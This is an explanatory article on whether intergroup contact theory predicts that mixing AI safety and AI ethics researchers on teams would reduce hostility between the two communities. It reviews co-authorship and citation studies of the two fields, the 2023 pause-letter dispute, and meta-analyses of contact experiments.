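# Intergroup contact theory and mixed teams of AI safety and AI ethics researchers

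## Contact theory and the two research communities

Intergroup contact theory is a theory in social psychology. Its central claim is that people who dislike another group become less hostile to it through direct interaction with its members, provided they meet under the right conditions. The American psychologist Gordon Allport set out this claim in 1954 in *The Nature of Prejudice*. Psychologists call a person's own group the ingroup and the other group the outgroup. Early studies dealt mostly with race relations in the United States. Researchers have since applied the idea to immigrants, religious groups, political opponents and, as Thomas Pettigrew (1998) notes in *Intergroup Contact Theory*, computer programmers.

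AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study the risks of artificial intelligence, but they get on badly enough to be candidates for intergroup contact too. Safety researchers work mainly on preventing severe harm from capable AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Ethics researchers work mainly on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems. Some members of each group distrust the other and have said so publicly and at length. One possible remedy is to put both kinds of researcher on the same team, and contact theory could help predict how such a team would fare. Nobody seems to have run the experiment on these two groups, though, so any prediction has to extrapolate from studies of sailors, tenants and footballers.

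### The four conditions

In a sentence quoted on the Tufts University page *Intergroup contact*, Allport names equal status and common goals first, then adds that the backing of law, custom or local atmosphere greatly strengthens the effect of contact. The version used today is Pettigrew's list of four conditions, drawn from Allport's book.

Equal status means equal standing within the situation, whatever the groups' standing outside it. Suppose a company asks a safety researcher and an ethics researcher to decide together whether a new model is ready for release. They meet as equals if both can block the release, but not if one can block it and the other can only file comments, even if their meetings are friendly. Pettigrew concedes that the term is hard to define and that researchers have used it in different ways. The important thing seems to be that both groups expect and perceive equality.

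The common goals condition requires participants to work actively towards something they can achieve or fail to achieve. Pettigrew's usual example is a sports team, whose members need each other to win. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher might have such a goal if they must deliver a single evaluation report under both their names by a fixed date, whereas a line about beneficial AI on the company website does not give them one.

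People can share a goal and still compete over it, so contact theory treats cooperation as a separate condition. The groups have to depend on each other's work and not be rivals. On a mixed team, the ethics researcher may know which loan applicants a model is likely to treat unfairly, while the safety researcher knows how to build the test software, so neither can finish alone. But if they have to bid for the same budget, each has a reason to want the other's half of the work to go badly.

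The last condition is support from authorities, law or custom. A manager can supply it by scheduling the joint work and counting it towards promotion, and colleagues can supply it by not showing disdain for the work. Custom is easy to underrate. In American public housing in the 1950s, white tenants of desegregated projects expected their neighbours to approve of friendliness towards black families, while white tenants of segregated projects feared ostracism for it. For AI researchers, the peers whose approval matters may be on social media rather than in the same workplace.

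The early evidence for the list of conditions came largely from places where people had little choice about whom they met. After the desegregation of the US merchant marine, white sailors' racial attitudes improved with each voyage alongside black crewmates. When London's public transport brought in black workers under poor arrangements, white workers turned hostile. Yet most studies found some improvement even where key conditions were missing, which is a problem for a theory that treats them as necessary. Pettigrew also complained that colleagues kept adding conditions, such as a common language or a prosperous economy, until the hypothesis would rarely apply.

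### How contact changes people

Allport predicted when contact would help but did not explain how, and Pettigrew proposed four processes. The first, learning about the outgroup, is the one most people think of, but it is fairly weak on its own because people readily treat a counterexample as an exception. The second is changed behaviour. Someone who has to treat a colleague decently every day finds it uncomfortable to keep despising them, and revises the attitude to match the behaviour. Repetition helps because familiarity itself tends to produce liking.

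The third process is friendship, which Pettigrew calls "affective ties." First meetings between groups make people anxious, and the anxiety usually fades with further meetings, though bad experiences can deepen it. In the last process, reappraisal of the ingroup, people come to see their own group's customs as one way of doing things among several. After a year on a mixed team, a safety researcher might question why other safety researchers settle arguments with probability estimates.

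Pettigrew thought friendship could set off all four processes at once, and added the opportunity for friendship as a fifth condition. His main evidence came from 1988 surveys of more than 3,800 people in France, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Respondents with friends from another nationality, race, culture, religion or class scored lower on every measure of prejudice. Living in a mixed neighbourhood made such friendships more likely but had no direct link to prejudice. Prejudiced people also avoid outgroup friends, which explains some of the correlation. Pettigrew estimated both effects, and the path from friendship to lower prejudice (−0.21, where zero means no relation) was stronger than the path from prejudice to fewer friends (−0.14). These estimates come from a statistical model of survey answers, so they support the causal explanation but don't prove it.

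### Hostility and disagreement

Contact reduces prejudice. *Intergroup Contact Theory*, a textbook chapter by Müller, Ninković and colleagues that shares its title with Pettigrew's article, defines prejudice as a negative attitude toward a group and its members, often based on stereotypes rather than experience. Suppose one researcher puts the chance that humans lose control of an AI system within twenty years at one in five, and another thinks it negligible. This is reasoned disagreement, not prejudice. Contact might convince each that the other is not a crank or a company stooge, but it gives them no evidence about the probability. If their estimates converged after six months merely because they had started having lunch together, the team would have lost a disagreement it needed.

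In practice, disagreement about AI risk and distrust of motives affect each other. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, identify the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as arguably one of the root differences between the communities, and observe that this disagreement feeds another, about whether people who voice the worry are acting in good faith. Someone who finds the danger absurd will look for another motive in those who talk about it, and will usually find one. Contact could address this suspicion of motives.

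### From one colleague to a whole group

Generalisation occurs when a better attitude towards the individuals someone has met extends to their whole group. Without it, a mixed team produces a few friendships without changing the wider dispute between the two communities. Pettigrew distinguishes this from generalisation across situations, which also often fails. For example, white American soldiers who had fought beside black soldiers in the Second World War thought much better of them but still favoured racially separate military stores. Better attitudes can also extend to outgroups that were not involved in the contact, though researchers have seldom studied this.

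Contact can improve relations between teammates without changing how they see the wider group. Müller and colleagues describe a football league that the political scientist Salma Mousa organized in Qaraqosh, a town in northern Iraq that the Islamic State had overrun. She recruited teams of Christian players and randomly chose half of the teams to receive three Muslim players each. After an eight-week season, Christians from the mixed teams were over 15 percentage points more likely than other Christian players to vote for a Muslim opponent for a sportsmanship award. Around a third of the mixed teams were still meeting to play long after the league ended. But their Christian members were no more willing than the other Christian players to visit a restaurant in a mostly Muslim city, and their trust in Muslim strangers barely changed. Similarly, an ethics researcher might be fond of a safety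 colleague and still think the colleague's field is a cult.

Self-selection makes this worse. Attitudes toward one person extend most readily to the whole outgroup when that person seems typical of it, but the people most willing to mix tend to be atypical. A safety researcher who already reads the fairness literature will be easy for ethics researchers to work with, but will do little to change their view of safety researchers in general. Pettigrew proposes playing down group membership at first and bringing it up once people trust each other. Ideally, they eventually come to think of themselves as one larger group, though many never do.

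The psychologist Stuart Cook tried something close to this sequence in the laboratory. Highly prejudiced white participants ran an imaginary railway over 40 sessions with a black and a white partner, who both secretly worked for Cook. Once the three were on good terms, the black partner described experiencing racial discrimination, and the white partner later condemned it. Afterwards, 40% of participants had sweeping changes of attitude, against 12% of a comparison group. Even with this much control over the team, which few employers could match, most participants did not change much.

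To compare results like these, researchers divide the size of an effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much it varies. If answers on a 100-point warmth scale have an SD of 20 points, a programme that raises the average by 2 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) reports an average effect of about 0.08 SD across the contact experiments it pools, which for a yes-or-no outcome it equates to a rise from 50% to 54%. (When a group splits evenly, the SD is 0.5, and 0.08 times 0.5 is 0.04.) The meaning of an effect also depends on the outcome measured. A count of outgroup friends can rise simply because the programme introduced people to each other, whereas a rating of the outgroup as a whole can rise only if participants' attitudes generalise beyond the people they met.

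### AI safety and AI ethics

According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields have older roots in technology ethics, the social study of science and safety engineering, and began to take their present form in the mid-2010s. AI safety began with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Its researchers now also work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), evaluation, control and governance. Many came to it through effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with available resources, or through longtermism, the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive today. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who observed its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close networks,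 shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and warned of a monoculture.

AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and science and technology studies. Its researchers gather at conferences such as FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and give particular weight to the experience of the communities that AI systems affect. Some of its topics have parallels in AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) pairs transparency in ethics with interpretability in safety, since both deal with opaque models. It also pairs accountability with scalable oversight, the problem of reliably supervising complex systems. Safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as one of justice.

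Ethics researchers complain most often that speculative catastrophes draw money, talent and political attention away from people already harmed by biased or exploitative systems. Bristow and colleagues report several other objections, including that safety researchers assign probabilities to disasters without evidence and that highly educated white men from elite institutions present their own priorities as humanity's. Ethics researchers also argue that talk of extinction benefits technology companies by making their products sound powerful and drawing regulators' attention away from copyright, surveillance and labour. Some have seen safety researchers dismiss their concerns as "pet issues", and some have suffered professionally for raising them.

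The harshest charge against AI safety comes from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the field to a bundle of ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism, and connect that bundle to eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeated the charge in November, so the dispute has continued since 2023. The charge is a weak argument against safety research, since a field with objectionable origins can still have a sound research problem, and Bristow and colleagues point out that the critics themselves are unsure how many AI developers hold these views. *Whose Safety?* also makes a stronger complaint, which anyone can check. AI companies publish frameworks that specify which dangers oblige them to act, and these frameworks mostly leave out discrimination. One exception is Nvidia's, under which unlawful discrimination at scale triggers review by an independent ethics committee.

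Safety researchers have grievances of their own. They argue that ethics researchers dismiss uncontrollable AI without a sound argument, and that fixing algorithmic bias while ignoring that danger is futile. They object to ridicule in place of reasons, such as calling the fear of catastrophe a fetish or language models "spicy autocorrect". They regard the eugenics charge as guilt by association, and some say that they too have faced social and professional punishment for raising a serious concern in good faith. They also doubt whether anyone could carry out what ethics researchers recommend, and some dispute that there is a funding imbalance.

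### The pause letter

Many of these grievances came out together in the spring of 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, counts 31,810 signatures. The letter's opening sentence, on the profound risks of AI systems with human-competitive intelligence, cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in support, a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

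The four authors rejected the letter. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their reply at length. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which their own paper had proposed. But they thought fearmongering about imaginary "powerful digital minds" had overshadowed these recommendations, and that the real problem was companies exploiting people and concentrating power now. The summary published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes the harm to "the acts of people and corporations" who deploy automated systems.

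Others were blunter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell described ignoring present harms as a privilege that some people don't have, and the reporter noted that Bender had called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing someone meant only that they endorsed that one sentence, and that short-term and long-term risks both deserved attention. The institute had already acknowledged discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers on its question-and-answer page.

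The two sides were closer on policy than the tone suggests. The letter's list included independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI and new regulators, little of which an ethics researcher would oppose. They disagreed mainly over whether the danger lay in the machines' future abilities or in the companies' present conduct. There was also resentment that scholars' work had been used to support a campaign they had not joined. A phone call before publication might have prevented the resentment, but it would have left the disagreement largely unchanged.

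### Why the labels fit badly

The letter's signatories had varied views. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, writing in *Communications of the ACM*, questioned 37 of them. Many neither expected nor wanted a pause, and many were not mainly worried about extinction. They shared a fear that companies were releasing poorly understood systems too fast. All of them worried about jobs, and some worried that a small, homogeneous group of designers would impose its values on the world, a standard complaint in AI ethics. The sample is too small to represent the tens of thousands who signed, but it shows that a signature was a poor guide to a person's camp. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another scholar whom the drafters cited, fits neither camp's stereotype. She has studied how present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war, and told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence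 to do so.

Bristow and colleagues call the division a false binary. They argue that the names "safety" and "ethics" are misleading. Longtermism is a position in moral philosophy, so "ethics" cannot belong to its critics alone, and a biased policing tool is a safety problem for the person it misidentifies. People also disagree about open-source models, the power of AI companies and the race between developers, and their combinations of views fit neither stereotype. Bristow and colleagues worry that repeated talk of two camps will lead people to sort themselves into one or the other.

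Where the boundary between the two communities is blurred, contact theory predicts that a first meeting should be easier, because the researchers don't feel like members of opposing groups. The meeting is also less likely to improve their opinion of the other community, because liking a colleague they don't see as a member of it doesn't change how they see the rest.

### A building, an employer or a task

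A plan to bring AI safety and AI ethics researchers together can involve co-location, a shared employer or a shared task. Co-location puts them in the same room or building, whether or not they interact. A shared employer gives them common management, which may or may not support their cooperation, and two departments can work for one company for years without meeting. A shared task requires them to interact in proportion to task dependency, meaning how far one person's work needs continuous coordination with another's. Task dependency can be high even when colleagues work in different cities, and it can be absent between people at adjacent desks. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) uses the term "compartmentalized coexistence", which fits the latter case.

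The housing studies give some idea of how much the difference matters. A third of the white tenants who only exchanged greetings with their black neighbours developed favourable racial attitudes, compared with half of those who had conversations with them and three quarters of those who dealt with them in several ways. Some of this increase must come from friendlier people starting more conversations, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of a seating plan.

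People can work together without discussing what divides them. Pettigrew describes neighbouring Catholic and Protestant farmers in Northern Ireland who helped each other with farm work but otherwise kept apart and avoided divisive subjects in conversation. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher could likewise build a very good testing tool together while having little other contact and never discussing their disagreements.

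## Separation between safety and ethics research

Contact theory is most useful where there is prejudice to reduce. The quarrel over the pause letter shows that some safety and ethics researchers think badly of each other, but a few dozen people could have produced many of the posts and interviews. Most researchers in either field may have no strong feelings about the other and never deal with it. If so, a mixed team would have less prejudice to reduce than a team of hostile colleagues, and its first months could leave members with either a good or a bad impression of each other.

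The best evidence on how far apart the fields are comes from their publications. One pair of researchers studied who co-writes papers with whom, and another studied whether authors discuss the other field's work.

### Who writes with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller released *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* in December 2025. They began with 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences. Four cover AI and machine learning in general, and five cover language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and SaTML (on secure and trustworthy machine learning). Roytburg and Miller kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 keywords for safety, such as "loss of control", or 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers whose main topic was neither safety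 nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

A paper counted as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and as mixed otherwise. Just under 10% of the papers were mixed, and the rest split almost evenly. Each author was labeled in the same way, based on all of their papers.

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together and measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of links that join two people from the same field. For example, a network might have five links between safety researchers, three between ethics researchers, and two that cross between the fields. Eight of the ten links stay within a field, so overall homophily is 80%. Seven links involve a safety researcher, and five of those stay within safety, so the figure for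 safety is 71%. For ethics it is three out of five, or 60%. The overall figure is higher than both because it counts each crossing link only once, whereas a crossing link lowers the figure for both fields.

In the network of 4,564 authors with at least two papers, homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. Two groups of similar size that mixed at random would score about 50%. Roytburg and Miller also compared the network with randomised versions, some with the labels shuffled among authors and others with the links rewired so that each author kept the same number. Homophily in the real network was higher than chance could explain.

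They also traced the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers through chains of co-authors. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lay on 58.0% of these routes, and the top 5% lay on 88.1%. The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection between the fields depends on a few brokers and would be easy to break. When they deleted the 100 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 85.8%, and when they deleted 400, it reached 90.7%.

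Their own comparisons weaken the claim of fragility. When they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the top 5% of authors still lay on 86.4% of the routes. In a large network of co-authors, most routes pass through the people with the most co-authors, whichever two groups the routes connect. Deleting 100 authors cut the top 1%'s share of routes to zero, but it did the same in both kinds of randomised network. The rise in homophily is better evidence, because it indicates that the best-connected authors work across the fields more than others do, though this may be partly because they write more papers and so have more chances to cross.

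The distances between authors don't suggest two closed groups either. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% in the networks with shuffled labels. But the share was even lower among pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%, and was 23.6% among pairs of safety researchers. Ethics researchers seem to form small, scattered clusters rather than one closed community.

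### How the labels affect the result

Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% are classified as mixed, 27% as pure safety and 22% as pure ethics. These shares are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that four in five collaborations are between authors who focus exclusively on one field.

Under the labelling rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would count towards both their labels. Every link between the fields must therefore involve a mixed author. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they labelled mixed authors, but the published percentages fit a network with only two labels. For every link between the fields, the safety figure of 73.5% implies 2.77 links within safety, and the ethics figure of 68.2% implies 2.14 within ethics. Same-field links therefore make up 4.91 of every 5.91 links, or 83.1%,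 which is exactly the overall figure. They probably assigned each mixed author to either safety or ethics, in which case some of the "same-field" links join two people who have each worked on both.

The rule also raises homophily automatically, because co-authors share at least one paper and its keywords count toward both their labels. Co-authors would tend to share a label if researchers were sorted by any other topic too, such as images and text. Shuffling the labels removes the link between shared papers and labels, so the shuffled networks can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from researchers' choice of partners.

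The keywords are loose. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a paper about testing a hiring tool for gender bias would match both lists. On 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords had a false positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model later removed irrelevant papers, but the safety and ethics labels still came from the keywords. Some of the 51% are therefore probably specialists who happened to use a word from the other list.

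AI safety researchers mostly write papers with each other, as do AI ethics researchers. The same is probably true of most neighbouring specialities in computer science, and nobody can say whether this gap is unusually wide without figures for another pair of fields. Roytburg and Miller have published their code and data, so others could repeat the analysis with mixed authors as a third group.

### Four modes of engagement

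In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (March 2026, since revised), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh examined what safety and ethics researchers write about each other's field. The 1,775 ethics papers they studied are the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT from 2018 to July 2025. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, which Roytburg and Miller had left out.

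A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score is 1 if the paper never mentions the other field, 2 if it does so in passing, 3 if it discusses the other field's positions, and 4 if those positions are its central topic. The integration score measures how far the paper combines the two fields' concerns. It is 1 if the authors stay within their own field's way of framing the problem or treat the other field only as an opponent, and 4 if they build a joint method or proposal that serves both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat scores below 3 as low, which produces four modes of engagement:

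| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

The total excludes 19 papers whose full text was not online. Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the remaining papers. In compartmentalized coexistence, authors mention the other field's concerns beside their own without discussing its positions. In critical bridging, they describe the disagreements and look for problems that both fields can work on. In radical confrontation, they reject the other field's framing, for example by arguing that fears of losing control of AI are based on abilities that real systems often lack.

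Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (26 papers against 6), while safety papers were about twice as likely to coexist with it or bridge to it. Safety papers also refer to the other field more often (40% do, compared with 25% of ethics papers), though most of these references are superficial. These findings give some support to ethics researchers who already suspect that safety researchers only profess concern for ethics, and a little to safety researchers who expect attacks from ethics.

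When safety and ethics research meet, it is often over whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of bridging papers and the same share of confronting papers discuss moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10% of disengaged papers.

### Silence and refusal

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't measure intent. A paper that never mentions AI ethics gets the same engagement score whether its author despises the field, has never heard of it or had no reason to bring it up. Many authors had no reason to, because work such as a proof about corrupted images doesn't need to discuss labour rights. A fifth of the disengaged papers are about robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs, and none of the bridging or confronting papers are.

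The 95.4% figure mostly reflects specialists sticking to their subject. Some papers counted as disengaged mention the other field, but too briefly to score higher. These make up 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers. The two fields' disengaged papers also overlap in topic. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by the risks and remedies they cover, 17% of the categories for disengaged ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those for disengaged safety papers came from the ethics list.

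The counts for the three rarer modes are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by rating papers themselves, including all 172 it had first put in a rare mode and 100 it had classified as disengaged. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own ratings where the reasons persuaded them, so the higher figures are not an independent check. The sample of 100 disengaged papers is small. If the model had misclassified just 2% of all the papers it labeled disengaged, it would have missed about 67, more than the total for critical bridging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", an effort to bring social science into safety research, although they call it a natural candidate for bridging.

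The 32 confronting papers are not necessarily hostile, because a courteous, detailed rebuttal would get the same scores as an attack on the other side's motives. Even if all 32 were attacks, they would make up less than 1% of the papers. A second language model coded the stance that authors in the three rarer modes took towards particular risks and remedies. It classed 71% of the 1,254 codings as endorsing the risk or remedy and only 17 (1.4%) as contesting it. These codings are weak evidence that the fields agree, because nobody compared them with independent human judgement and 17 is a strangely low number for a set that includes 32 confronting papers.

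### Attitudes

Neither pair of researchers measured how safety and ethics researchers feel about each other. Co-authorship depends on departments, funding and who needs which skills, so two people can like each other and never write a paper together. Papers probably also understate hostility, since reviewers and editors tend to discourage insults. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a quarrel on social media, at conferences, in the press and in public wagers between opposing researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their papers may not capture what happens on social media or on forums such as LessWrong, where many safety researchers post. They leave it to sociologists and anthropologists to study whether the communities themselves can be reconciled, and note that the existing fieldwork on AI safety is partial and that there has been little on AI ethics.

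Bristow and colleagues give reasons to think that the two communities are both distant from and hostile to each other. They report that in many cases the communities have not interacted substantively, so they talk past each other and animosity becomes more likely. They also think that traditional and social media exaggerate the conflict. Yet they withheld some of their references to protect individuals, and because the topic was so sensitive, they named none of the people from either community who had commented on their drafts. These precautions suggest that there is some hostility between the groups, in addition to a lack of contact.

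Most likely, a small number of people are openly hostile and a much larger number have little to do with the other field. Even so, an ethics researcher who has never met a safety researcher may know the safety field mainly through its most abrasive posts. The average recruit to a mixed team probably has less prejudice for contact to reduce than one would expect from the public argument, and some recruits will already have worked on both subjects.

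No published survey appears to have asked safety and ethics researchers what they think of each other. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety research, their beliefs about risk and how various arguments changed their views ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). It grouped respondents as safety researchers, academics and industry professionals, with no separate group for ethics researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* comes closest, with 93 respondents from across both fields, but it asked about research methods and collaboration, not what the two groups think of each other.

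A useful survey would ask members of each group how warmly they feel towards the other group, whether they think it argues in good faith and how many of its members they know. An employer could ask recruits the same questions before a mixed team starts work. Without those answers, if the team gets on well six months later, the employer won't know whether contact reduced hostility or there was none to begin with.

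## The average effect of contact in experiments

An employer who surveys a mixed team at the start and again after six months needs to know roughly how much change to expect. Four reviews have estimated the average effect of contact through meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. In 2006, Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled studies of every design. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, included only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. Lowe included only preregistered experiments, in which researchers publicly fix the main outcomes before they analyse the data. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, pooled preregistered and unregistered experiments.

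| Review | Studies | Average effect | Average for registered experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515, mostly observational | 0.43 SD | None had an analysis plan |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 experiments | 0.39 SD | 0.02 SD (3 experiments) |
| Lowe | 41 experiments | Registered only | 0.08 SD for contact alone, 0.13 SD for contact plus other activities |
| Clochard | 61 experiments | 0.29 SD | 0.15 SD (24 experiments) |

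On a 100-point warmth scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, Pettigrew and Tropp's average effect is almost 9 points. Clochard's figure for registered experiments is 3 points, and Lowe's figure for contact alone is less than 2.

### From surveys to experiments

Pettigrew and Tropp's collection covered more than 250,000 people in 38 countries, but Paluck, Green and Green point out that only 5% of the studies were experiments. Another 71% were surveys that asked people about their contact and their attitudes. The remaining 24% compared people who had contact with people who hadn't, without assigning them at random. In one of these, a class of high-IQ children met people with physical disabilities during a four-week course, and the researchers compared that class with one other. Tolerant people seek out contact, so studies without random assignment can make contact look more effective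 than it is.

Pettigrew and Tropp replied that the more rigorous studies in their collection found larger effects, which suggested that poor methods were hiding the benefits of contact. They saw "little need to demonstrate further contact's general ability to lessen prejudice". But only eight of their experiments measured outcomes a day or more after the contact. In one of the others, a gay man answered students' questions for 90 minutes, and the researchers tested the students within the hour.

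Paluck, Green and Green found 27 experiments that met their stricter standard, 25 of which reported enough detail to pool. The average barely changed, which is good evidence that the association isn't entirely due to tolerant people seeking out contact. Of the 27 comparisons they could make, 24 favoured contact. But the average fell to 0.20 SD without the studies of prejudice against disabled people, and no experiment on racial or ethnic prejudice had participants older than 25.

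The three experiments with analysis plans had an average effect of 0.016 SD, compared with 0.451 SD for the rest. They tested doorstep conversations about transgender people in Florida, computer classes that mixed Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria, and shared rooms for Norwegian army recruits. Three experiments are too few to establish that contact does nothing, and they differed from the rest in more than their analysis plans, since none concerned disability. Still, the gap suggested that something was inflating the other results.

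### Publication bias

The likely cause was publication bias, the tendency for studies with statistically significant results to get published more often than studies without them. Journals sometimes reject the latter, and researchers sometimes never write them up. A related problem is p-hacking, in which researchers try several outcomes or methods of analysis and report the one that gives a significant result.

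Selective publication exaggerates effects most when studies are small. Suppose contact improves attitudes by 0.1 SD, and a researcher assigns 50 people to contact and 50 to a comparison group. Chance alone would typically move the estimate by about 0.2 SD in either direction, so the estimate would have to be at least 0.39 SD to pass the usual test for statistical significance. If journals published only the studies that passed, the average published estimate would be above 0.39 SD, about four times the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group, an estimate of 0.09 SD would pass, and the published average would be much closer to the true effect.

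If this is happening, small studies should show larger effects than big ones, and in Paluck, Green and Green's collection they did. Extending this trend to a hypothetical study of infinite size, they predicted an effect of −0.01 SD. The range of uncertainty ran from −0.46 to 0.43, so they could not rule out either no effect or the full 0.39 SD.

Preregistration helps avoid this problem because a registry entry stays public even if the results disappoint. Lowe searched three registries and found 53 suitable experiments among 2,483 entries, with results available for 41 of them. These covered 39,623 people in 23 countries. He counted only the outcomes that researchers had named in advance as primary, and on average the papers reported 92% of them. In this set, small experiments didn't report larger effects, and results didn't cluster just above the threshold for significance. The 12 experiments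 without results could still bias the average, because if researchers abandoned them after finding no effect, even 0.08 SD is too high an estimate.

Clochard instead tried to correct the wider literature for bias. One correction, which extrapolates from small studies to large ones, lowered the average from 0.29 to 0.24 SD. Another sets aside the significant positive results, because researchers may have p-hacked them, and estimates the true average from the rest. It gave 0.17 SD. This second correction removes about two fifths of the original average and leaves a figure close to the average for registered experiments, although Clochard describes the corrected effect as only marginally smaller. All of these estimates are above zero, so contact probably helps on average, though much less than the early reviews implied.

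### Why the two newest averages differ

Most of the gap between Clochard's 0.29 SD and Lowe's 0.08 SD comes from unregistered experiments, which averaged 0.38 SD in Clochard's collection. But Clochard's average for registered experiments is still almost double Lowe's, partly because Clochard and Lowe asked different questions.

Lowe's estimate of 0.08 SD is for the effect of contact alone, and comes from 25 experiments with comparisons such as mixed football teams against unmixed ones, where only the teammates differ. Clochard also included experiments that compared a whole programme with no programme, in which participants might receive job training or lectures along with the contact. Lowe's average for comparisons of that kind is 0.13 SD, close to Clochard's 0.15 SD.

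Clochard and Lowe also chose outcomes differently. Clochard used all the main outcomes in each article, whereas Lowe used those the researchers had registered as primary. For 13 experiments in both Lowe's review and an earlier version of Clochard's, Lowe calculated an average of 0.04 SD and Clochard 0.12. Lowe included online contact and Clochard didn't, but this can't explain the gap because the online experiments in Lowe's review had larger effects than the others.

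For an employer deciding whether to mix two existing teams, 0.08 SD is the more relevant figure. An employer who plans to add training and facilitated discussion could hope for a slightly larger effect, but those additions might be responsible for the difference. At youth camps in West Bengal, boys who attended had better attitudes than boys who stayed at home, by 0.15 SD among Hindus and 0.10 SD among Muslims, and the new friendships lasted at least a year. Yet campers on teams that were half Muslim did no better on average than campers on teams that were a fifth Muslim. Lectures on an inclusive national identity seem to have produced part of the camps' effect.

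The Florida experiment separated the effect of contact from that of conversation more cleanly. Canvassers who asked residents to take the perspective of transgender people raised tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 SD. In Lowe's reanalysis, sending a transgender canvasser added about 0.1 SD at the first follow-up and had no clear effect after that. For a mixed team, a session in which each researcher has to explain why a colleague's worry is reasonable might achieve more than seating them at adjacent desks. Adding other activities to contact doesn't always help, though. A job-training programme in Afghanistan gave local people more than 300 hours with migrants and did not change their attitudes.

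The choice of comparison group can also make contact look more effective than it is. In the Nigerian computer classes, men in mixed classes discriminated less than men in single-religion classes, but mixing hadn't reduced their prejudice. The men in single-religion classes had become more discriminatory than men who took no class, apparently because they had bonded with their own group. Across the five experiments that allow such a check, Lowe found no general harm from time spent with the ingroup. If such harm did occur among AI researchers, a mixed team might compare well with an all-safety or all-ethics team mainly because the single-field team had made its members more partisan.

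### The four conditions in the reviews

The reviews give little support to the claim that contact needs Allport's four conditions to work. Pettigrew and Tropp found benefits in samples that weren't reported to meet them. Lowe identified 14 face-to-face experiments that met all four, and their average effect was slightly below the overall average of 0.08 SD. Among those that also lasted at least four hours, it was only about 0.05 SD.

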